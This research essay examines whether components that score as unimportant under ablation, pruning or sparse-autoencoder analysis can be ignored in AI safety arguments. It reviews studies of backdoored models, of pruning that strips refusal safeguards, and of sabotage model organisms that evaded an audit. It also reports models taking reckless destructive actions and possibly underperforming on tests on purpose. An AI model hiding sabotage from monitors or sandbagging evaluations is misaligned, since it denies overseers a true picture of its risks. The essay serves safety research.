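On questions of fact, three standard scores ranked the first MLP block between 9th and 13th of the 24 blocks and layers, but the swap ranked it first. In one example, the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but a swap from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. Over 500 pairs, the swap had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing the same block. Cancelling signs can't explain this gap, because Guo and colleagues squared the changes in both cases. Wrong information from the block apparently does more damage than no information.

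Keeping only the top two entries in the new ranking and zeroing the other 22 preserved 78.5% of the normal logit difference, compared with 26.4% for the top two in the zero-ablation ranking. The pattern reversed on the recipient-naming task, where zeroing the first MLP block did more damage than swapping it, and late attention layers were most sensitive to swapping. A reviewer who checked only that task would have had little reason to look for the first MLP block's role in recalling facts.

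### Cancellation across coalitions

Evidence is scarcest for the kind of cancellation that affects Shapley values. Raskutti and colleagues know of no work on causal Shapley values showing that cancellation is frequent, which is a good reason not to assume it is common just because it is mathematically possible. But their remark concerns input features rather than model components, and a lack of evidence that cancellation is frequent doesn't show that it is rare.

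In GPT-2-small, contributions change sign between coalitions. Based on Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements, the Shapley value for the 118 heads outside the recipient-naming circuit is only about an eighth the size of the group's larger effect. This cancellation is substantial, but the evidence covers one group of heads in a small model on one task. Aghilar and colleagues measured every coalition of ten heads, but only as averages over prompts.

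A study could settle how often effects cancel by recording each component's effect on each prompt in each coalition, in a current large model, and publishing the whole distribution instead of one average per component. It would need to sample components from the bottom of the usual rankings as well as the top. The coalitions should include the intact model and versions missing only one or a few components, because these are closer to states that could occur in use than a model with half its components switched off.

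Such a study would also need safeguards against false changes of sign. McGrath and colleagues found that resample ablation results varied widely with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so each measurement should use several replacements, and an effect should count as negative only if it stays negative across them. The output measure should be a logit difference or another measure without a floor. At least one version should track a harmful answer, because a component could have consistent effects on ordinary answers but mixed effects on harmful ones.

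The amount of computation looks manageable for a large laboratory. Measuring 1,000 components on 1,000 prompts in 100 coalitions means measuring 100 million effects, which takes at most 200 million runs of the model. At 100 tokens per prompt, that is 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions that developers use to train a large model.

For each component, the researchers could then compare the signed mean, the mean absolute effect and the largest effect. If components with large absolute effects nearly always had large signed means, cancellation would be a minor problem and reviewers could focus on dilution. If many of these components had signed means near zero, ranking by a signed average would be unsafe even on familiar prompts. The comparison would miss effects too rare to appear in the 1,000 prompts.

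## Whether harmful behaviour sits in components that look unimportant

Even if large effects never cancelled out, a reviewer could dismiss a dangerous component after measuring it only on ordinary inputs, which are usually what researchers have. How much this matters depends on whether harmful behaviour tends to rely on components that otherwise do little.

Most of the evidence comes from *backdoors*, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model to appear in response to a trigger. Backdoors are convenient to study because researchers know the trigger, so they can remove components and measure how often it still works (the attack success rate).

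### Neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and doesn't trust the result. The customer has clean test data but no idea what the trigger might be. Liu and colleagues ran such networks on clean data and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the final stage that scans the input for patterns. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

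| Task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | Identifies the wearer as one chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | Reports the next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Recognising traffic signs | A Post-It note | Misclassifies the sign | 98% | 35% |

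The planted behaviour therefore depended heavily on neurons that looked unimportant on clean data. They looked unimportant because their outputs stayed close to zero until the trigger appeared. Positive and negative outputs could not have cancelled in the average, because these neurons output only zero or positive numbers.

The neurons that responded only to the trigger ranked just above idle neurons, which responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues removed the idle neurons first, which had no effect. They then removed the trigger neurons, followed by the ones that did the network's normal work. Attack success collapsed only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer. A reviewer who inspected a handful of neurons from the bottom of the ranking would mostly have found idle ones.

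This method works only if the planted behaviour relies on neurons that normal functions mostly don't use, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the two share neurons. Their final defence therefore adds some retraining on clean data after pruning. Pruning can also introduce a risk, since Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone can build a language model that becomes harmful only after a user prunes it.

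### Pruning language models without the trigger

The results are much weaker in language models. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of pruning attention heads from BERT, an older language model that they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. They tested two backdoors, one triggered by an unusual sentence structure and the other by a writing style, such as that of the Bible. Most of the strategies removed the heads that seemed least informative on clean data, and none used the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues then retrained the pruned model on clean data and measured how often it classified negative sentences with the trigger as positive.

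With retraining alone, this happened 41.7% of the time for the sentence-structure trigger and 35.4% for the style trigger. The best pruning strategies lowered these rates to 31.7% and 28.1%, but retraining at a higher learning rate without pruning gave 33.4% and 28.2%. The differences between these two approaches are well within the reported variation between runs, so it is hard to credit much of the improvement to removing unimportant heads. Some of the remaining errors may also be ordinary mistakes on oddly written sentences.

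*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader claim that planted behaviours occupy a smaller part of a model than its general abilities do. If so, pruning should destroy a backdoor before general abilities. The study pruned backdoored language models in five ways: removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights within each layer, or randomly chosen weights. Each strategy removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of its targets. The study measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

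The claim was partly supported for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of their original level. For backdoors that make a model's answers negative in tone, the same kinds of pruning cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44.

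Hughes and colleagues conclude that the first behaviour is localised and the second is not. The contrast looks modest after correcting for guessing. The models kept a little under 60% of their above-chance MMLU performance. The backdoor for tone kept 57% of its success, almost the same share, and the backdoor against refusals kept between a third and a half. The refusal backdoor also works only if the model can still write a usable harmful answer, so general damage may explain some of its decline.

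At 90% pruning, MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing, but the tone backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the behaviour persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades. The judge, itself a language model, may instead have classified broken text as negative. Testing the same pruned models without the trigger would help to separate these explanations. Either way, pruning is not a reliable way to remove this behaviour.

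### Disabling single heads

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B and made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the earlier text. This lets information through but stops the head from selecting any of it. Within the layers they had already identified as critical, it lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger.

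These heads clearly matter on triggered inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have looked unimportant on ordinary ones, which a reviewer without the trigger would need to know. It also doesn't show that any one head is responsible for the behaviour. For the original trigger, the reduction was between 39.8% and 43.2% whichever head Lin and colleagues disabled. If a single head were responsible, disabling it should cause a much larger reduction than disabling its neighbours. The even results suggest that almost any disturbance to the layer weakens the trigger. The effects also can't be additive, since three reductions of 40% would exceed 100%.

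Lin and colleagues then trained the same model to respond to two further triggers. The layer the backdoors depended on most changed from layer 18 to layer 4, and disabling one head there now lowered the success of the original trigger by an average of 93.6%, up from 40.2%. A ranking of components made before further training may therefore be unreliable afterwards, even for behaviour the model already had.

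### Finding the components with the trigger in hand

Pruning works far better when researchers use triggered inputs to choose which components to prune. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing a trigger with its averages on harmless requests and on harmful requests without a trigger. They selected neurons whose activation rose sharply or changed sign, about 0.1% of the total, and shrank those neurons' weights to a small fraction of their original size. Across five models and four ways of planting a backdoor, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on general tests.

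A standard pruning method that ignores triggers left attack success at 29.9%, and two methods designed for models like BERT left it at 31.1% and 31.8%. Pruning halved the backdoor's success without targeting it, so some of the planted behaviour may well depend on weights that score low on ordinary text. But the standard method also noticeably harmed the models' general performance, and a damaged model is worse at everything, including giving harmful answers.

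The neurons that Li and colleagues selected would probably have looked unimportant on ordinary inputs, since suppressing them together reduced general performance only slightly. The same is probably true of most groups containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, so this does little to distinguish the group. Li and colleagues identified it by comparing ordinary inputs with triggered ones.

Li and colleagues reached the 2.9% figure without the exact triggers, using strings they found by searching for text with a similar effect. Using the real triggers gave 2.5%. They still needed to know what kind of harm to look for. Ordinary safety training, which doesn't require locating the neurons, also worked on three of the five models, reducing attack success to between 1% and 3%, but left it above 50% on both Llama models.

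The best evidence for averaged scores comes from COAR, the regression method that Shah and colleagues used to predict the effects of ablation. They trained an image classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object and put a small blue square on half the training pictures of airplanes. Adding the square to other test pictures made the network mistake many of them for airplanes, and accuracy fell from 89% to 37%.

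To find the filters responsible, Shah and colleagues took ten pictures, each with and without the square, and computed a COAR score for every filter on every picture. For each filter they then calculated

τ = (mean score with the square − mean score without it) / standard error of the difference

A filter with a strongly negative τ hurts the correct answer mainly when the square is present. Ablating the 25 filters with the most negative τ, out of 2,306, raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most one percentage point.

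This counts against the idea that averages are useless for finding harmful components. Each COAR score averages over thousands of random ablations, and τ averages again over pictures, yet ten pairs were enough. This was arguably an easy case, with a conspicuous trigger and a small network, but the additive scores worked, and Shah and colleagues didn't have to measure any interactions.

However, Shah and colleagues needed to know the trigger to run the method as they did, and they describe the task as localising *known* backdoor attacks. The first mean in the formula can't be calculated without pictures of the square. COAR does give each picture its own set of scores, so a reviewer could search a large unlabelled test set for pictures with unusual scores before averaging dilutes them. That might work without knowing the trigger, but only if the trigger appears somewhere in the data.

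### Components that hold harm back

Components that prevent harm, as k does in v = 6 · i · (j − k), can also look unimportant on ordinary tasks. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on general instructions. For each example, they multiplied the weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. They took the absolute value of each estimate before averaging across examples.

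They then looked for weights that ranked high on refusals but not on general instructions. Removing such weights, fewer than 3% of the total, took attack success on the 7-billion-parameter model from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Someone who checked only the general tests would have seen a modest decline in quality and could have missed the loss of nearly all the model's safeguards. (Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so not all of these answers were necessarily useful to one.)

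Some of the weights behind refusals look important, however. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that also mattered for general instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Refusing a request requires understanding it, so refusing and following instructions rely on many of the same weights.

Removing the weights at the opposite end of the ranking, those with the lowest refusal scores, made the model slightly more resistant to one kind of attack, and its general accuracy held up. Removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened the safeguards. As a group, the lowest-scoring weights seem to have slightly reduced refusal, although hardly any of them would have stood out individually.

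This matters in practice because developers routinely prune models to make them cheaper to run. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that detects when a prompt looks adversarial and then protects the components needed for refusal. In tests on three language models, it gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning at the same amount of computation.

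Training can also make refusal less concentrated. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, identified the neurons that a model's refusals depended on most and gradually switched them off while training the model to keep refusing. By the end of training, all of these neurons were off and other parts of the network had to produce the refusals. In tests on four models, pruning attacks then had little success even when they removed three times as many neurons as before, and some other attacks also became less effective. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not consider attackers who retrain the model.

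Spreading refusal out like this should make a model safer, but the added redundancy may leave a reviewer with many low scores instead of a few high ones.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to separate from the rest of a network than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Someone who plants a backdoor trains the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise, which rewards the model for keeping the two behaviours apart. Ordinary training doesn't separate a tendency to give bad medical advice, for example, so clearly from other behaviour. The tendency may develop together with useful abilities and depend on many of the same components.

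The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models produce harmful answers once an attacker has got past their refusals. Nobody had planted this ability in the models. Orgad and colleagues scored each weight by its estimated contribution to harmful answers, set aside the weights that also mattered for harmless tasks, and removed the highest-scoring of the rest. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers.

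Pruning left general performance mostly intact, though the models followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless requests, including some about personal finance. Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues had found using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. When they also disabled refusal, so that the pruned model could not decline, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

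These weights look unimportant on ordinary tasks partly because the method excludes any weight that scores high on those tasks. But the method could have failed, as it did in a control experiment where Orgad and colleagues could not remove factual knowledge in the same way without wider damage. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not reproduce the drop in harmful answers. A reviewer who ranked weights on harmless tasks alone would therefore have placed some of those most relevant to harmful answers well down the list.

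Orgad and colleagues averaged signed effects over examples of harmful answers, so positive and negative effects could have cancelled out and hidden some relevant weights from the search. They claim to have found a set of weights that the mechanism needs, but not the whole mechanism. A small amount of training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

The separation also seems to depend on a model's training. It was clearer in models with safety training than in the versions that had only learned to predict text. Orgad and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its stages of training and saw the separation emerge gradually, especially after the stage that trains the model on preferred answers. A model that had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training showed no separation once they disabled refusal. In models like that one, the components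 behind harmful answers may also do useful work, in which case they would not look unimportant.

Orgad and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. They identified a sparse set of weights that contributed to the wider misbehaviour. Removing those weights before the narrow training reduced the spread but still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. In most cases, removing weights identified using one kind of bad behaviour also reduced the spread from another. The researchers trained the model on the narrow behaviour but did not train it to generalise that behaviour.

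Image models provide similar evidence. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, can mistake a household object for a taxi if someone writes "taxi" on the picture. This weakness came from ordinary training. Shah and colleagues used COAR on 15 pairs of pictures, with and without computer-generated writing, to choose about 300 components (0.4% of the total). Ablating them raised accuracy on pictures with such writing from 51% to 89%, and did not reduce accuracy on pictures without it. It also raised accuracy on photographs with real writing from 54% to 86%. So the examples used to find the components need not match the eventual threat exactly, if they trigger the same mechanism.

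Harm can also fall on a group of people or a type of input without any single trigger, as when the recipient-naming circuit did badly on inputs about kisses and necklaces. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning could remove a large share of an image classifier's weights with little change in overall accuracy, but that the resulting errors fell disproportionately on certain classes and on unusual or difficult pictures. Alex Okeson and colleagues have similarly warned that a feature-importance score averaged over a whole population can hide harm to a subgroup.

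Shah and colleagues' experiments include two examples of harmful behaviour in components that look unimportant. In one, a network classified birds with 87% accuracy overall but only 64% on its worst subgroup. Using 20 training examples from each subgroup, the researchers identified 210 of the network's 22,720 filters to remove. Removing them raised worst-subgroup accuracy to 83% without lowering average accuracy. Those filters would have looked unimportant as a group if judged by overall accuracy, although they accounted for most of the gap between overall and worst-subgroup accuracy.

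The other network classified photographs of celebrities, with 96% accuracy overall and 47% on its worst subgroup. Ablating 26 filters raised worst-subgroup accuracy to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5%. Those filters helped on most photographs but did serious damage on a few. An average over all the photographs would have made them look useful, so a reviewer who searched for hidden harm only among low-scoring components would have missed them.

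## What a safety argument can infer from an unimportant component

Developers of the most capable models now publish written arguments about how much risk their models pose. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form as a structured rationale for believing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Importance scores bear mainly on trustworthiness. A reviewer who finds nothing alarming in the high-scoring components would like to conclude that the whole model is safe, but that requires an inference about all the components nobody has studied.

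### The inference and its premises

In its simplest form, the inference has two steps:

- The component scored below a threshold on a reference distribution.
- Therefore, ignoring it changes the estimated chance of harm in deployment by very little.

Ignoring a component means reasoning about a simplified model in which that component stays at its baseline, then applying the result to the full model that people will use. The conclusion follows only with five more premises:

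1. The metric tracks the harm.
2. The reference inputs cover deployment.
3. Averaging does not cancel or dilute the component's effects.
4. Many small omissions do not combine into a large one.
5. The estimated score is accurate.

How well a metric tracks harm depends partly on its units. Suppose a component's effect never exceeds 0.01 on any input. If the metric is the log-odds of a harmful answer, a change of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.01, so a risk of one in a million stays at about one in a million. If the metric is the probability of a harmful answer, the same change could raise the risk from one in a million to about one in a hundred. A logit difference on the recipient-naming task has no known connection with harm. A reviewer would need a metric that scores harmful outputs directly and evidence, perhaps from a model with a planted behaviour, that the metric changes when harm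 becomes more likely.

Coverage can be written as an inequality. Let W be the largest ratio between an input's probability in deployment and its probability in the reference distribution. Then

average |e| in deployment ≤ W × average |e| on the reference distribution

where e is the component's effect on an input. If the two distributions are similar, W is close to 1 and the score carries over. But suppose a phrase occurs in one reference prompt in a million and an attacker puts it in every prompt. W is then at least a million. If some deployment input could never appear in the reference set, W is infinite and the score sets no limit at all. Recent real conversations, like those that Williams and colleagues replayed, are good evidence of coverage for ordinary use. They are poor evidence about people who are trying to find unusual inputs.

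To show that an average does not hide a large effect, a reviewer needs the individual absolute effects, including the largest, for different inputs and coalitions. A strong adversarial search that found no case where the component matters would add some support.

Accuracy is easier to check. The reviewer can draw a random sample of low-scoring components and measure their effects exactly. If all 300 components in a sample are below the threshold, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all low-scoring components exceed it. That is a good result for the estimation method, but 1% is still about 2,300 neurons in the smallest model whose neurons Li and Subramani studied.

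### Small omissions that combine

Suppose that a reviewer ignores 100 components, and that removing any one of them alone changes the log-odds of harm by at most 0.01. If their effects are additive, removing all 100 changes the log-odds by at most

100 × 0.01 = 1

The total would typically be nearer 0.1 if the signs were random, but a reviewer can't assume that. Even a change of 1 multiplies the odds by up to 2.7, which may be acceptable if the risk is one in a billion but less so if it is one in a thousand. The limit also grows with the number of ignored components. To keep the total within 1 for 229,376 neurons, the threshold for each would have to be about 0.000004.

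If the components interact, the limit of 1 no longer holds. The 100 components form 4,950 pairs. Let s be the largest interaction between any two of them, and suppose for now that there are no interactions among three or more. The combined effect is then at most

100 × 0.01 + 4,950 × s

With s = 0.01, this is 50.5, even though no component has an effect above 0.01 by itself. To keep the pairs' contribution within 1, the reviewer would have to show that every pair's interaction is below about 0.0002, and would still have 161,700 triples to consider. In the worst case, the 100 components are fully redundant, so each has no effect by itself, but together they account for all of the harmful behaviour.

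The 118 heads outside GPT-2-small's recipient-naming circuit provide a rough real example. The joint effect of 1.44 that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured in the intact model is only about 0.012 per head, yet it is nearly two fifths of the loss from ablating every head. (The heads' separate effects vary, so the average is only a summary.)

The best evidence on this premise comes from removing all the ignored components at once. This test measures what the reviewer wants to know, the difference between the full model and the simplified one, and it includes every interaction among the removed components. It takes only one extra run per prompt, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it doesn't cover untested prompts or states in which only some of the ignored components are disabled. Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations of partial removals that did far more damage than random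 ones.

A developer could also avoid the inference by deleting the ignored components and releasing the simplified model, so that people use the same model the reviewer analysed. Deleting components usually reduces performance somewhat, and it can remove safeguards, as Wei and colleagues showed by deleting fewer than 3% of a model's weights. The simplified model would therefore need its own safety tests.

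### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse wrote for Anthropic in 2024, comes closest to a full safety argument from components. ASL-4, one of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, covers models with abilities such as autonomous AI research. The sketches concern sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines safety tests or human oversight. They are hypothetical, and Grosse thinks none of them fully succeeds.

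The interpretability sketch relies on a sparse autoencoder or something similar, a second model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The developer looks for features connected with deception or harmful plans and monitors them in deployment. If features of "high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. To validate the method, a red team trains deliberately misaligned models, known as *model organisms*, and the developer checks whether the monitoring catches them.

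The central claim is that the model cannot carry out sabotage without setting off the monitoring. This implies that everything other than the few monitored features is unimportant, in the sense that no combination of unmonitored features, and nothing the autoencoder fails to capture, is enough for sabotage.

Ablation provides only limited support for this inference. If disabling a feature stops a model organism from committing sabotage, the feature was necessary for the sabotage in that model. Another model might use different features, just as backup heads in GPT-2 can partly replace a name mover head. The developer might also have missed relevant features, or the model might use a mechanism that features describe badly.

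One reply is that monitoring can be valuable without being certain to work. Suppose the same feature proves necessary for sabotage in 14 model organisms. If those organisms were a random sample of the ways a real model might go wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that the feature is necessary in at least 80% of cases. Catching 80% of attempts and acting on every alarm would reduce the risk fivefold. The sampling assumption is weak, however, because nobody knows how closely deliberately misaligned models resemble accidentally misaligned ones. The developer must also find the feature without tuning the search to the same 14 models, since otherwise the results on those models would be little evidence that it is necessary in others.

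Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern in the first place. By design, they almost never activate when the model behaves well, and a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. If a feature activates once in 100 billion tokens and the training data contain 10 billion, the feature has about a 90% chance of never appearing in them. Even if the autoencoder did learn the feature, its average importance on ordinary text would be zero or close to it, so it would look much like a dead feature, which never activates on anything.

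Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways around this. Researchers could learn the features from a version of the model without safety training, from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, or by prompting or perturbing the model until it misbehaves. They could also start with harmless settings, because a model playing a dishonest car salesman may use a deception feature that would also activate if it lied about code containing a backdoor.

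These ideas all change the reference distribution so that the silent component activates. They also assume that a feature found in one setting will play the same role when the deployed model misbehaves spontaneously. Experiments could show that this is likely, but high confidence would require realistic examples of that misbehaviour, which developers hope never to see. The sketch treats finding reliable features of high concern as an unsolved problem.

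### Pruned attribution graphs

Attribution graphs raise the same problem on a single prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2025 to trace how a language model produces a particular next word. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute built from features. It treats the active features as nodes and draws an edge for each direct effect of one on another. It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt.

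A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up each node's influence on the output along all paths. By default, they keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, typically about a tenth of the nodes.

Taking absolute values doesn't solve the omission problem. If a graph has 5,000 nodes and the top 500 carry 80% of the influence, the other 4,500 average about 0.004% each. Together they account for a fifth of the total, even though none looks worth studying on its own.

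The most worrying omissions were never in the graph, so pruning can't explain them either. A feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node. That includes features that another feature suppressed and features that respond only to a trigger absent from the prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and ignored another.

These limits are acceptable for a researcher who wants to understand a surprising answer. The researcher can form a hypothesis from the graph, then change the features it highlights and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, the discarded nodes matter less. But this explains only one output, and a graph for a different prompt may contain different features.

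### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. The activation x is the sum of a reconstruction and an error:

x = x̂ + error

All the named features are in x̂. The error is an unlabelled part of the model's computation, and anyone who argues only from the features is treating it as unimportant.

Researchers often report how much of the activations' variance an autoencoder's reconstruction explains, which is also an average. If a direction is active on only one token in a million, and on that token contributes as much variance as everything else combined, omitting it would lower the share of variance explained by about 0.0001 percentage points. An autoencoder could therefore explain 99.9% of the variance and still omit the direction that carries a rare harmful behaviour.

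The error also affects the model more than its size suggests. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with autoencoder reconstructions and found that this disturbed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as random changes of the same size. This is evidence against treating the error as harmless noise. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. Its prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

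This makes it unattractive to remove the unexplained part by releasing a model that runs on the reconstruction alone. The remaining option is to study the error as a separate component. A reviewer could ablate it on harmful prompts, patch it between triggered and untriggered prompts, or let the adversarial search alter it along with the features. If the behaviour persists when only the error can carry it, the list of features is missing something important.

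*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The reconstruction-quality figures seem especially likely to cause this, because a reader can easily mistake the share of variance explained for the share of possible behaviours explained.

### What developers' reports rest on

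Anthropic's published risk assessments mostly avoid the strong inference. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 using capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), which describes the work behind that report, concluded that the traditional approach based on capability, alignment and control was inadequate for today's models.

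In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic argues against dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6. It considers such goals unlikely given the model's training, found no sign of them in its tests, and doubts that the model could have hidden them. It also claims that the model has limited ability to reason covertly and carry out complex plans. None of these claims depends on showing that a particular component is unimportant.

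Interpretability does contribute to the safety argument. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model's internals, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in a broad range of contexts. It does not expect the investigation to have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to judge definitively from them alone. In its assessment, it assumes that rare, undiscovered forms of misalignment may exist.

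Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) comes closer to claiming that a component is unimportant. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with the model's awareness that it was being tested. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Anthropic treats this as some evidence against misalignment that appears only when the model believes a situation is real.

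That is an inference from a small effect to a limited role, and it needs the same premises as any other such inference. The researchers might have suppressed only one of several representations that do the same job, or the test scenarios might have missed the situations in which awareness matters. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal this kind of misalignment, and it relies primarily on monitoring real use inside the company. Used this way, the result seems to be reasonable supporting evidence.

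The April document also describes a model organism that Anthropic trained to add flaws to code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behaviour. The behaviour also did not appear under the company's current pattern of internal use, but a new tool could have made it appear. If a reviewer had scored the model's components on the audit's prompts, the ones responsible for the sabotage would probably have looked unimportant.

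### Uses that survive

An importance ranking is still a sensible way to decide which components to inspect first, if the scores are measured accurately. A mistake in the ranking only delays finding a dangerous component, provided the reviewer doesn't later treat the unexamined components as safe. An honest report would state how many components the reviewer examined and on which inputs, and would draw no conclusion about the rest.

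Explaining an observed output is also much easier than ruling one out, because the relevant input is available and the components responsible were active. The Claude Mythos 5 system card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Developers can learn from this finding even if they understand very little of the rest of the network.

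A safety argument can rule out a behaviour only if all five premises hold for inputs that nobody has seen. The evidence on cancellation, backdoors and sparse autoencoders gives little reason to accept all five together. Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues do not yet extend to large language models.

### Whether the layers fail independently

A low importance score can support a safety argument without proving that the component is safe. Such arguments usually combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, as Nanda recommends, and each needs only to lower the estimated risk. How much a low score lowers that risk depends on how likely a dangerous component would be to score high.

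Suppose that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model contains a harmful mechanism. A ranking of its components then turns up nothing suspicious. If half of all harmful mechanisms would have shown up in the ranking, and harmless models never raise an alarm, the suspicion falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

If the scores would not have revealed a harmful mechanism, a 10% suspicion that one exists stays at 10%, however carefully the researchers computed them. Developers could estimate how often the scores reveal such mechanisms by having one team plant varied behaviours in models and another rank the components without knowing the triggers. They should report this detection rate in any safety argument that relies on a clean ranking.

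Nanda's argument for layering checks also depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap. The table below takes the example of two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases and adds partial overlap and a third check. In the table, some cases escape every check, perhaps because the trigger never appears in the test data, and the checks fail independently on the rest.

| Cases that every check misses | Missed by one check | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
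| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all the checks miss the same 5% of cases, a second check nearly halves the number of missed cases, but a third adds almost nothing. Importance scores and behavioural tests are likely to miss the same cases if researchers run them on the same prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger for a harmful behaviour, the behaviour doesn't appear and the components responsible for it stay inactive.

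Monitoring in deployment can observe the triggers that real users supply. With Anthropic's model organism, for example, the monitoring system detected the harmful behaviour that the audit had missed.

But these layers share some assumptions. Anthropic divides its April assessment into the risk that the model attempts something harmful and the risk that the attempt succeeds. It describes the sources of evidence as often independent, but both parts rely on tests of the model's ability to act covertly. If the model deliberately underperformed on those tests, Anthropic could overestimate its chances of both finding bad intentions and stopping bad actions. The company considers this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

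The assumption has also become harder to defend as models improve. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

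Evidence about components would add more to a safety assessment if it came from inputs that the behavioural tests don't use. Researchers could score components on transcripts of harmful behaviour, as Orgad and colleagues did, or activate internal states directly rather than through prompts. Estimates computed from the weights, like those of Wu and colleagues, would depend even less on test prompts if researchers could extend them to large trained models.
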